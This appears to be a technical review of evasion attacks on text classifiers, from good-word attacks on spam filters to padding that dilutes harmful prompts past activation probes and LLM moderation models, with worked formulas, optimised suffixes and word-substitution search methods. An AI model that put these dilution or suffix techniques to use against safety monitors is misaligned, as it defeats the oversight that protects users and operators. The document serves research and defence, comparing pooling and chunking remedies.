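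If features can take any value, the spammer can find a message that costs at most *k* times the minimum, for any *k* above 1. The lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost, and the spammer can find that feature by testing one at a time. Words are harder because each is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But the spammer doesn't need to know this about every word. When all changes cost the same, Lowd and Meek's search always finds a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

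The search starts from a message that passes the filter and repeatedly reduces the number of changes, either by undoing an unnecessary one or by replacing two with one. It cannot stop far from the minimum. To see why, suppose the margin is 1.0 and the search has stopped at five changes, although two other changes would have been enough.

1. The two better changes remove at least 1.0 between them, so the stronger one removes at least 0.5.
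2. None of the five current changes is unnecessary, so any four of them remove less than 1.0.
3. Those four form two pairs, and at least one pair must remove less than 0.5.
4. Replacing that pair with the stronger of the two better changes leaves a message that still passes, with four changes instead of five.

The search would have found this replacement, so it could not have stopped at five. The full proof also covers cases where the two sets of changes overlap.

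Lowd and Meek then ran the search on the Hotmail filters, 1,000 times for each filter and set of candidate words. A change meant adding or disguising one word. These are the medians:

| Candidate words | Naive Bayes: changes (queries) | Maximum entropy: changes (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 23 (261,000) | 10 (119,000) |
| 1,000 most frequent words | 34 (25,000) | 12 (10,000) |
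| 1,000 random words | 31 (23,000) | 12 (9,000) |

More than half of the results were within 17% of the minimum number of word changes, and the worst was 50% above it. The medians exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search could not find a starting point. Among the remaining messages, the hardest to get past naive Bayes took more than 700 changes, and one search used 6.5 million queries.

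The bottom two rows show that the search worked as well with a thousand random words as with the thousand most frequent ones, although random words made a message look more like spam when the spammer added them without feedback. Feedback helps because a random list contains some good words, and the spammer can find them by querying the filter. Cutting the candidates from 23,000 to 1,000 also reduced the number of queries by about nine tenths, but the spammer then needed 8 to 11 more changes against naive Bayes and 2 more against maximum entropy.

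Even so, optimising one message over the full dictionary took about four times as many queries against naive Bayes as finding a list that works for half of all blocked spam. Lowd and Meek designed the search to be easy to analyse, and *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later solved the linear case with fewer queries. It looks directly for a message that passes with little change, without first estimating the filter's weights. It also covers filters with curved boundaries, provided that either the flagged or the passing messages form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Reconstructing such a boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, but finding one message that passes with little change need not. The method assumes that an attacker can submit any combination of feature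 values, which a writer of real emails often cannot do.

### Good words against a detector for email agents

Developers still build linear filters, and the old attack still works on them. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) describes a detector for AI assistants that read and send email. It looks for messages with planted instructions, such as an order to forward private data. Several linear classifiers score the words of the email, and further checks compare its instructions with what the user asked for. A logistic model, which is also linear, combines the results into one risk score.

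Hashmi and colleagues padded attacks with harmless text chosen in three ways. Random benign emails did not reduce recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches. The benign emails with the lowest risk scores had a modest effect. Words with the most negative coefficients in the model, such as "please" and "design", reduced recall at the detector's strict threshold when repeated before or after the attack in a one-to-one ratio. The researchers give the direction of each effect but no recall figures for padding, so it is unclear how many attacks got through or how many words each needed.

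The order matches Lowd and Meek's. An email with a low score still contains mostly neutral words and perhaps some incriminating ones, whereas a list taken from the coefficients contains only the strongest words. Repeating a word also helps, because the detector's main text classifier, unlike a filter that records only whether a word is present, gives a word more weight the more often it occurs, although each repetition adds less than the one before.

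Hashmi and colleagues set the strict threshold to avoid false alarms, and it flagged 8 of 339 harmless texts that contained suspicious phrases. But it caught only 2.3% of the attacks in one outside benchmark even without padding, so a sender of those attacks would hardly need to add good words.

In a separate test, they replaced three strings that were specific to one benchmark: the target email address, the word "confirmation" and the name of a tool. An attacker who knows what a detector learned from can make such changes without querying it. The changes reduced the recall of a simpler detector, which used only text and rules, by about a third, from 82.4% of 500 attacks to 55.4%. Recall for the version that also compared the email with the user's request fell only from 92.8% to 91.6%.

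A spammer can also find good words on one model and use them against another. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, computed "magic words" on a linear classifier, added them to spam, and found that filters based on the language models BERT and GPT-2 were both susceptible. However, these filters read at most 32 tokens of each message, so words at the front can push the spam itself past the limit. Random words would do the same, so a comparison with random words is needed to tell how much the choice of words contributed.

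### Rewriting the message with a language model

A spammer can now have a language model rewrite the whole text instead of adding words to it. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make spam less aggressive, replace spam-like words and keep all the links. They then sent the rewritten spam to SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. For comparison, they also used a fixed dictionary to replace more than 750 typical spam words with milder alternatives. Neither method used feedback from the filter, so both are informed perturbations.

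They ran the test once with the original email headers and once with only a minimal set.

| Headers | Dictionary replacement: passed | Language model: passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) |
| Minimal | 0 of 189 (0%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |

Josten and Weis's abstract presents the 73.7% and 0.4% figures together, but they come from different header conditions. With original headers, more than nine in ten rewritten messages still failed to pass the filter, probably because it could identify many of them from their headers alone. With minimal headers, the filter let 91% of the spam through before any rewriting, and the 137 messages come from the remaining 9%. Most of the spam counted in their 95.8% figure had also passed without being rewritten.

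GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to rewrite 262 of 1,401 messages with original headers and 44 of 181 with minimal ones. If refusals count as failures, the success rates are about 8% and 56%. The newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95% of the same requests. Josten and Weis note that their spam was almost 20 years old. They ran SpamAssassin in its default configuration and describe no training on local mail, so the experiment is a weak test of a well-trained Bayesian filter. Other filters may also be vulnerable to rephrasing. *Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025) cites a study by Afane and colleagues in which rephrasing by language models substantially lowered the detection accuracy of Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint.

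Rewriting's advantage over dictionary replacement is plausible for a filter that adds up evidence, because a rewrite changes whole sentences and can remove many incriminating features at once, while dictionary replacement swaps only single words. Rewriting also changes the meaning more. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the rewritten texts averaged about 0.8 in similarity to the originals, while most texts from dictionary replacement stayed near 1.

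Josten and Weis spent $2.45 rewriting 1,443 messages, or about 0.17 cents each. Writing a personalised phishing email from scratch costs a similar 0.2 to 0.4 cents, according to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026). At Josten and Weis's success rates, and ignoring refusals, each rewritten message that gets past the filter costs about 1.8 cents with original headers and 0.23 cents with minimal ones. The spammer can then send that one text to thousands of addresses.

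## When does plain benign padding work?

Plain padding, which requires no specially chosen words, can get a harmful text past a classifier that averages its evidence over the whole text, processes only part of it, or was trained on much shorter texts. Even neutral words can help against a classifier that averages word weights, because it divides the same total by more words. They do not change the score of a filter that only adds up the weights.

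### Averaging token scores

Some detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. The simplest kind gives every token a score and takes the mean. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write this as

score = (1/*n*) Σ **w**·**x**ⱼ

where *n* is the number of tokens, **x**ⱼ is the activation vector of token *j*, and **w** is a learned set of weights.

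Suppose a request consists of 20 harmful tokens that score 8 each, and the detector flags any text whose mean score is 0 or higher. If the attacker appends *n* tokens of ordinary text scoring −2 each, the mean becomes (160 − 2*n*) / (20 + *n*). This reaches 0 at 80 filler tokens, so the request passes with 81. If each filler token scores +1 instead, the mean is 1 + 140 / (20 + *n*), which always stays above 1. A detector that uses the maximum token score gives 8 in every case.

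| Filler tokens | Mean, filler at −2 | Mean, filler at +1 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 3 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 80 | 0 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 180 | −1 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 980 | −1.8 | 1.1 | 8 |

In general, if *m* harmful tokens score *h*, the filler scores *f* and the threshold is *t*, the attacker needs about *m*(*h* − *t*) / (*t* − *f*) filler tokens, as long as *f* is below *t*. A request twice as long therefore needs twice as much padding. The threshold matters even more, since lowering it from 0 to −1 increases the padding needed from 80 tokens to 180, and at −2 no amount of this filler is enough. The formula is approximate for a real language model, where a token's score also depends on the tokens around it.

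### Moving the threshold

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested this attack on a mean-pooled detector of harmful prompts, first at the default threshold, a harm probability of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0. The detector still worked with two benign sentences appended, but it flagged only 81% of harmful prompts with four sentences, 30% with six and 6% with eight. With eight sentences, 90% of the attacks got a harmful answer from the model the detector was protecting.

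The mean score had fallen from 7.86 to −3.8, but benign prompts scored about −24. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore lowered the threshold to about −18, where the detector flagged 1% of benign prompts. It then caught every padded prompt they tried, with up to 256 appended sentences. As they added text, the mean levelled off near 0, the average score of the filler.

This result may be weaker than it looks. If the filler itself scores about 0, a long benign text made of the same sentences would also score above −18, and the detector would flag it, unless the sentences score much lower when no harmful request precedes them. The 1% rate cannot show whether they do, because it describes benign prompts scoring around −24. The detector's listed settings also include a limit of 128 prompt tokens. If that limit applied in this test, most of the 256 sentences never entered the average, and the score levelled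 off because adding more sentences no longer affected it.

Filler that scores far below ordinary text could still push the mean under −18. Bosco and Srinivasan searched for a suffix that would do this, testing 64 candidates in each of 150 rounds. They optimised it on one set of harmful prompts and tested it on another, where it lowered the median score from 7.8 to −7.7. At the default threshold, the detector went from flagging all of these prompts to flagging none, and attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%. At the calibrated threshold, it still flagged all of them. The suffix moved the median about three fifths of the way to −18, and it is unclear whether a longer search would have succeeded.

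### Giving high-scoring tokens more weight

A detector can also resist padding by changing how it combines the scores. Bosco and Srinivasan weighted each token by its own harm score:

score = Σ *a*ₜ*s*ₜ, with *a*ₜ = exp(τ*s*ₜ) / Σ exp(τ*s*)

Here *s*ₜ is the score of token *t*, and τ sets how much extra weight high scores get. At τ = 0 the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as τ grows it approaches the maximum. In the worked example with τ = 1, a harmful token counts about 22,000 times as much as a filler token, so the attacker would need about 1.8 million filler tokens instead of 80.

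In their test, the weighted score stayed at 57 with up to 256 appended sentences, well above the threshold of 6, which again gave a 1% false positive rate. The suffix that had sharply lowered the mean reduced the median weighted score only from 46.0 to 45.7. A suffix they optimised for 200 rounds against the weighted score itself also failed to evade the detector.

The model processes text from left to right, so appended text cannot alter the activations of the tokens before it. An attacker who appends text can therefore add low scores but cannot reduce the high scores already there. Text placed before the request could change those scores, but these experiments tested only appended text.

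Relying on high scores makes false alarms more likely on long benign documents, because they have more chances to contain a high score. Kramár and colleagues found that probes with learned attention weights flagged too many long benign inputs. One of their alternatives adds up the highest token score from each of several scoring rules. Another takes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average.

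Averaging scores over a window protects against isolated errors. If one benign token scores 8 and its neighbours score −2, the window's plain average is −1, whereas a maximum over tokens would flag the text. Twenty consecutive harmful tokens still produce a window score of 8, however much filler follows them. But if four filler tokens separated each harmful token from the next, every full window would average 0, the same average as in the original attack with 80 filler tokens. Breaking up a request like this may also make it unintelligible.

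### Text the classifier never reads

Many classifiers ignore everything beyond a maximum input length, such as the 32-token limit of Tang and Li's spam filters. Filler placed before the harmful text can push it past that limit. The attacker needs enough filler to reach the limit, regardless of the margin or the filler's score. Filler placed after the harmful text gains nothing from truncation, because it doesn't push any of the harmful text past the limit.

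Truncation does not always reduce accuracy on naturally long texts. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, examined a detector that compares each text with 100 labelled examples. One of its two parts uses a sentence encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens. On prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, the encoder still scored a harmful prompt higher than a benign one in roughly 76% to 81% of pairs, because the harmful content ran throughout these prompts and so appeared in the part it read. An attacker can instead put enough padding before the harmful content that the encoder reads none of it.

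Another of Ronchetti's tasks was to check whether an answer agreed with a source passage. The question and answer came after the passage, so truncation cut them off in every input longer than 1,000 tokens. But truncation alone does not explain the poor results. The encoder did little better than chance even on short, untruncated inputs, and removing the length limit did not help.

### Lengths not seen in training

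The other part of the detector compares a language model's activations, which change with the length of the input. All 100 labelled examples were at most 256 tokens long. On harmful content, Ronchetti found that this part ranked 74% of pairs correctly for short prompts but only 55% for prompts over 1,000 tokens, averaged over two language models. Using longer labelled examples for longer prompts raised the figure to 72%. Scoring each long prompt in windows of 256 tokens and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 83%. Unfamiliar length and dilution therefore both contributed to the drop.

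Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated the effects of length and dilution in moderation models. They surrounded harmful texts from public benchmarks with Wikipedia passages, making inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. As a control, they filled the same lengths with repeated copies of the harmful text. Average recall across 13 models fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with Wikipedia filler, but only from 85.4% to 67.5% with the copies. Length alone thus accounts for about 18 of the 51 percentage points lost with Wikipedia filler, and dilution for most of the other 33.

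Some models coped much better than others. The table shows recall with Wikipedia filler.

| Model | 250 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

WildGuard's collapse was partly due to outputs that contained no valid verdict, which Chen and colleagues counted as errors. At 32,000 words, these made up about 40% of its outputs.

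The attention mechanism in these models, which determines how much each token contributes to the verdict, can have an effect similar to explicitly averaging token scores. Chen and colleagues analysed six models and found that the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest inputs. When they hid everything except that passage, recall on long inputs rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Showing the models only the same amount of filler instead reduced recall to 24.0%, so shortening the input was not enough by itself to raise recall.

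Recall in the six models also fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was conversation, computer code or Chinese text, so the filler did not need any particular vocabulary. Passages on the same topic as the harmful text hid it slightly less well than random ones. The position of the harmful text mattered more than the content of the filler. In prompts of 16,000 words, recall was about 31 points higher when the harmful text stood at the beginning or end than when it stood further in. The short neutral note that flipped none of Jev's 264 verdicts was a much milder test, because it came at the end and changed the proportions of the document far less.

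General-purpose language models also struggle with diluted text. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that the models adjusted their estimates of how much harmful content a text contained, but got worse at identifying the harmful sentences as mixed texts grew longer.

Heavy padding can also make the attack fail, because the language model behind the filter must still find the request and act on it. Chen and colleagues' main test measured only the moderation models' classifications, not whether a language model complied. They also tested prompts from an existing attack that hides harmful requests in long benign text to make a language model comply. The six moderation models caught 65% of these prompts on average.

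Training on long inputs may prevent much of the loss. Kasundra, Praharaj, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *AprielGuard*, trained a moderation model on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and tested it on 282 texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, some with malicious passages inserted at various positions. It caught 96% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones. For prompt injections and similar attacks, it caught 98% and wrongly flagged 11% of texts without attacks. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it caught only 78% of unsafe texts. The same team created the training data and the test, so the model may do less well on padding that differs from theirs. Kramár and colleagues also found that long training inputs raised the cost of training probes more than tenfold for similar results.

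### Flagging a text if any segment looks harmful

Splitting the text before classifying it is a much older remedy. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, divided each email into segments and treated it as spam if at least one segment was spam. This is multiple-instance learning, in which the training labels apply to whole emails and the learner must work out which segments are responsible. If *p*ⱼ is the probability that segment *j* is spam, then

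P(email is spam) = 1 − Π (1 − *p*ⱼ)

Good words can lower the probability for the segment that contains them, but not for the others.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested several ways of splitting emails. One cut the email in half, and another sorted its words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and neutral ones. They trained each filter on one batch of emails and tested it on the next, after adding up to 500 good words to half of the spam. They set the thresholds so that 90% of flagged messages were spam.

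| Filter | Recall, no words added | Recall, 500 words added |
|---|---|---|
| Segments by word type | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Segments by halves | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression, unsplit | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Naive Bayes, unsplit | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Half of the spam had no padding, so naive Bayes, with a recall of 0.5, probably missed almost all of the padded messages. Cutting emails in half is also easy to counter, since a spammer can put good words in both halves. Sorting by word type does not depend on position, but its recall still fell to 0.743 when the researchers added every good word that the filters used to every spam message. Recall for logistic regression fell to 0.057.

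The any-segment rule can add false positives because innocent text no longer offsets a spam-like segment. For example, it could flag an employee's message that quotes a scam email to warn colleagues. Even without an attack, the filter that sorted by word type gave spam a higher score than legitimate mail in 94.6% of pairs, compared with 98.1% for logistic regression. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried discarding everything except the spam-like words. Good words then had no effect, but recall never exceeded 0.757.

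False positives also accumulate with the number of segments. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign segments, independently of each other, it will flag 47% of benign texts that have 64 segments. Chen and colleagues measured this growth when they split inputs into chunks and flagged a text if the moderation model flagged any chunk. These are the average false positive rates for six models, with the number of chunks in brackets:

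| Input length | 64-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 21.8% (4) | 14.2% (1) |
| 4,000 words | 44.3% (64) | 22.2% (8) |
| 32,000 words | 75.5% (512) | 34.9% (64) |

With 512-word chunks, the increase from 14.2% to 34.9% is roughly 0.4% for each additional chunk. This is low, probably because Chen and colleagues had removed every Wikipedia passage that any of several moderation models flagged as unsafe. Ordinary documents could produce more false alarms. Larger chunks reduce false alarms but allow padding to dilute harmful text more within each chunk. When Chen and colleagues chose the chunk size by input length and left some inputs whole, the false positive rate was 29.4%, compared with 16.9% without splitting, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 64.9% to 82.0%. At 32,000 words, the models processed nearly three times as many tokens as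 they did without splitting.

Taking the highest score across chunks can work badly on texts unlike those a classifier was designed for. Prompt Guard 2, a small prompt-injection detector from Meta, reads at most 512 tokens, so Kasundra and colleagues applied it to overlapping chunks and used the highest score. On long records of AI agents' work, it caught 75% of attacks but also flagged 71% of benign records, so it barely distinguished between the two. On standard collections of attacks and benign prompts, its false positive rate was 17%. Agent records differ from ordinary prompts in content as well as length, so taking the maximum may not explain the whole increase.

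A defender can raise the threshold for texts with many segments. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1% with 64 independent segments, the classifier can wrongly flag only about 0.016% of benign segments. The higher threshold reduces the harmful segment's margin above it, so padding can still help an attacker even when it no longer dilutes the score.

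## How do attacks that replace words search for the ones that matter?

Most word-replacement attacks delete each word in turn, measure how far the classifier's score falls, and then try replacements for the words whose deletion lowered it most. This often succeeds within a few hundred queries. More thorough searches change fewer words or succeed more often, but some need a hundred times as many queries. The rules for which replacements are allowed usually affect success more than the search method does.

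### The parts of a substitution attack

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) divides a substitution attack into a goal, a set of allowed replacements, constraints on the changed text, and a search.

Most published experiments count any wrong label as a success, even when the attack makes the classifier flag a harmless text. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced the TextFooler attack and found that it easily made real news articles look fake to a detector, but that making fake articles look real was much harder. Only making fake articles look real is evasion, so a success rate that combines the two can overstate the danger to a filter.

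TextFooler takes up to 50 candidate replacements for each word from a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. Other attacks find replacements in the dictionary WordNet or in HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning. BERT-Attack uses a language model to generate words that fit the context. Some attacks misspell words instead. The edits in *TextBugger* (2018) include deleting a letter, inserting a space and substituting a look-alike character. A reader can still easily recognise the word, but the classifier may not.

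The constraints then rule out some candidates. TextFooler requires a replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word. It also compares the old and new texts with a sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors, and rejects the change if the vectors differ too much.

If *T* possible replacements remain for each of *W* words, the search has to choose among (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 altered texts. Twenty words with four replacements each give about 95 trillion.

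### Ranking the words of a short message

Suppose a spam filter with a threshold of 2.0 gives the message "claim free prizes today" a score of 3.5. Each word has three allowed replacements, and the effects of the replacements add up. The scores are invented.

| Word | Score without the word | Best replacement | Score with that replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 3.0 | collect | 2.6 |
| free | 2.6 | complimentary | 2.9 |
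| prizes | 2.4 | awards | 2.8 |
| today | 3.4 | now | 3.4 |

TextFooler's search, known as greedy search with word-importance ranking, goes through these steps:

1. Submit the original message (1 query).
2. Submit four versions that each lack one word (4 queries). Deleting "prizes" lowers the score most, followed by "free", "claim" and "today".
3. Try the three replacements for "prizes" (3 queries) and keep "awards", which brings the score to 2.8.
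4. Try the three replacements for "free" (3 queries) and keep "complimentary", which brings it to 2.2.
5. Try the three replacements for "claim" (3 queries). With "collect" the message scores 1.3 and passes.

The attack takes 14 queries and changes three words. If more than one replacement would get the message past the classifier at the last step, TextFooler keeps the one that best preserves the meaning.

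Plain greedy search skips the ranking and tests every replacement for every unchanged word before each change. The first round takes 12 queries and selects "collect". The second takes 9 and selects "awards", which brings the score to 1.9. Changing two words therefore takes 22 queries, including one for the original message. The ranking had put "claim" third because deleting it lowers the score by only 0.5, although replacing it lowers the score by 0.9. Trying every combination would take 255 queries.

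For a text of *W* words with *T* candidate replacements per word, ranked search needs at most about *W* + *WT* queries, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. Plain greedy search can need on the order of *W*²*T* queries. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues' attack averaged 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words, 1,134 on reviews of about 215 words, and 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words.

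### Random words as a baseline

In the *TextBugger* experiments, changing 10% of the words at random flipped between 0.8% and 2.7% of classifications, depending on the classifier and the set of film reviews. The full attack, which had access to the models' weights, flipped 80% to 95% of classifications while changing about 4% to 10% of the words.

Jin and colleagues ran a narrower control that picked the positions at random but still chose each replacement by its effect on the score and changed the same share of words. Among texts that BERT had classified correctly, the success rate fell from 87% to 21% on short film reviews, from 87% to 14% on news and from 96% to 34% on a task about pairs of sentences. The rates with random positions are probably higher than TextBugger's random rates partly because the attack still optimised the replacements. It also changed more words, between 17% and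 22%.

Yoo and colleagues also replaced words in random order, but the order made much less difference. With WordNet synonyms, the success rate stayed within one percentage point of the rate for ranked search in all five combinations of classifier and dataset. The two findings are compatible because Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. Such an attack eventually reaches the important words in any order, so ranking mainly reduces the number of words changed. But with HowNet replacements, random order lowered the success rate by between 2 and 20 percentage points.

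### Greedy, beam and population searches

Beam search works like greedy search but keeps several of the best texts after each round instead of one. The genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) keeps a population of altered texts, combines pairs of them and makes further replacements. Particle swarm search also keeps a population, but mixes each text with its own best earlier version and the best text found so far. The standard comparisons of search methods date from 2018 to 2022 and tested them on BERT and older, smaller networks.

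Yoo and colleagues gave all these methods the same replacements and constraints. These are their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with WordNet synonyms:

| Search | Success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% |
| Ranked by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% |
| Plain greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% |
| Beam, 8 texts | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% |
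| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks, and the last column covers only reviews on which every method succeeded. Plain greedy search changed half as many words as ranked search but used about six times as many queries. Particle swarm search succeeded most often, but it used about 120 times as many queries as ranked search and changed slightly more words.

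On short film reviews, the searches with large populations used many more queries than beam search without succeeding more often. Beam search succeeded on 65.8% with 303 queries, the genetic search on 65.6% with 1,063, and particle swarm on 65.4% with 2,078. Across all 15 comparisons, the genetic search beat the eight-text beam search only once, although it used more queries in 11 of them.

An attack can also undo or change its earlier replacements. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a local search in which each step replaces another word, restores an original word or swaps one replacement for another, whichever improves the score most. The paper uses this search in existing attacks without changing the replacements those attacks can choose from.

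| Task and classifier | Original search: success (queries) | Local search: success (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, BERT | Ranked greedy: 78.6% (128) | 92.9% (614) |
| Long film reviews, LSTM | Genetic: 94.6% (2,257) | 99.3% (665) |
| Film review sentences, BERT | Particle swarm: 89.4% (1,642) | 89.6% (344) |
| Long film reviews, BERT | Particle swarm: 94.8% (5,375) | 94.2% (4,332) |

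Local search clearly improved on ranked greedy search but used about five times as many queries. It matched particle swarm search with fewer queries, though only slightly fewer on long reviews.

In *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022) likewise restored original words once an attack had succeeded, and used a small genetic search to find new replacements for the words still changed. On long film reviews, TextFooler fooled BERT 99.1% of the time and changed 8.7% of the words, while BERT-Attack fooled it 96.5% of the time and changed 6.6%. Zhao and colleagues' method succeeded 99.6% of the time and changed only 2.3%. It took 98 seconds per review, compared with 2,477 for the original genetic attack, but they note that the method's repeated searches need many queries.

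Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. TextFooler succeeded against BERT on short movie reviews 92.8% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but only 78.6% of the time in Liu, Lu and colleagues' tests. Liu, Lu and colleagues left out very short texts and counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than a quarter of the words.

### Searching with verdicts alone

Deleting words from a flagged text to find the important ones works poorly when the classifier returns only verdicts, so Lowd and Meek tested words on barely flagged messages. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead starts by replacing words at random until the text passes, which can alter much of it. The attack then looks for the important words by restoring or swapping a few at a time. If the classifier flags the text again, the attack gives more weight to the positions it just changed and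 avoids restoring them later.

Yu and colleagues allowed 2,000 queries per text and counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than a quarter of the words. These are the results for BERT on long film reviews:

| Attack | Feedback | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Scores | 50.9% | 5.0% |
| Particle swarm | Scores | 60.3% | 3.7% |
| Earlier genetic attack for verdicts | Verdicts | 77.0% | 4.8% |
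| TextHacker | Verdicts | 81.5% | 3.4% |

This does not mean verdicts are more useful than scores. The two score-based attacks need many queries before they become effective, and the comparison leaves out ranked greedy search, which works well with few queries.

Much of TextHacker's success comes from random word replacement. When Yu and colleagues restored randomly chosen words instead of following the learned weights, the attack still succeeded on 81.0% of texts but changed 5.3% of the words. The weights mainly kept the successful texts closer to the originals.

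### When does greedy search come with a guarantee?

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general, but that greedy search comes close to the best set for certain classifiers. Let *f*(*S*) be the highest output for the attacker's desired label when the attacker may change only the words in the set *S*. The function is submodular if changing one more word helps a smaller set at least as much as a larger set that contains it:

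*f*(*X* ∪ {*w*}) − *f*(*X*) ≥ *f*(*Y* ∪ {*w*}) − *f*(*Y*), for *X* ⊆ *Y* and *w* outside *Y*

When changes have diminishing returns, greedy search with *m* changes achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best objective value that any *m* changes can achieve.

For the proof, we measure the objective as a gain over the original text. Suppose the best *m* changes would gain *G*. Adding all of them to the changes already made would close the remaining gap to *G*. Because returns diminish, at least one of them would close 1/*m* of the gap by itself, and greedy search picks a change at least as good. After *m* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*m*)^*m* of *G*, which is less than *G*/*e*. With two changes, the gap is at most a quarter of *G*, so greedy search gets at least 75% of the best gain.

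Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified networks:

- The first is a convolutional network, which applies pattern detectors called filters to short windows of words. The windows must not overlap, all the output weights must be non-negative, and every replacement must raise or preserve the response of every filter. The proof also omits the softmax layer and dropout, a technique that switches off random units.
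- The second is a recurrent network, which carries information from one word to the next. It may carry only a single number, with positive weights and an activation function that rises ever more slowly.

Practical classifiers rarely meet these conditions. The LSTM in Lei and colleagues' own experiments had 512 hidden units.

Even when the conditions hold, a guaranteed reduction in the score does not by itself ensure that the score crosses the threshold. Suppose a message has a margin of 1.2 and the best five changes would lower its score by 1.5. Evasion is possible, but the search is guaranteed to lower the score by only about 0.95. Success is guaranteed only if the best possible reduction is at least about 1.6 times the margin. If the best reduction is smaller than the margin, no search can succeed with that number of changes.

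Liu, Lu and colleagues checked 300 texts on three classifiers, including BERT, and found that the objective was submodular for only one text. In one example, a replacement raised BERT's probability for the wrong label by about 2.9 millionths when made alone but by 4.8 millionths after another replacement, which cannot happen if the objective is submodular. They proved a bound for their local search that also covers objectives that are not submodular, but it weakens the further the objective is from submodular.

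A single tiny violation is enough to make a function not strictly submodular, so greedy search can still work well without strict submodularity. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, which would explain why greedy search performed almost as well as beam search.

Testing one change at a time can also fail when random variation in the classifier's output hides the effect of the change. Lei and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that used dropout while classifying, which made its outputs vary at random. They used gradients to pick five words at a time and tested combinations of replacements. On emails, this succeeded 45.3% of the time, compared with 24.9% for greedy search one word at a time, and took about a quarter as long. They attribute part of the improvement to the larger effect of changing five words, which was easier to distinguish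 from the noise.

### How much success depends on changing the meaning

Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 of TextFooler's altered film reviews. The judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time and rated their similarity at 0.91 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues, whose judges were far less satisfied, argue that questions about similarity are misleading, since people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. They also ran a grammar checker and found that half of TextFooler's texts had more errors than the originals.

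They then used human ratings to set stricter similarity thresholds, both for individual words and for the whole text, and rejected any replacement that introduced a grammatical error. The search stayed the same. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Task | Original constraints | Stricter constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
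| Image captions, sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Mixed genres, sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Removing the threshold on word similarity raised success the most, to between 53% and 87%, whereas dropping the grammar check added less than two points. Under the stricter constraints, a more thorough search raised success very little. On short film reviews, a genetic search succeeded 12.0% of the time with about 4,400 queries, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search with 27 queries.

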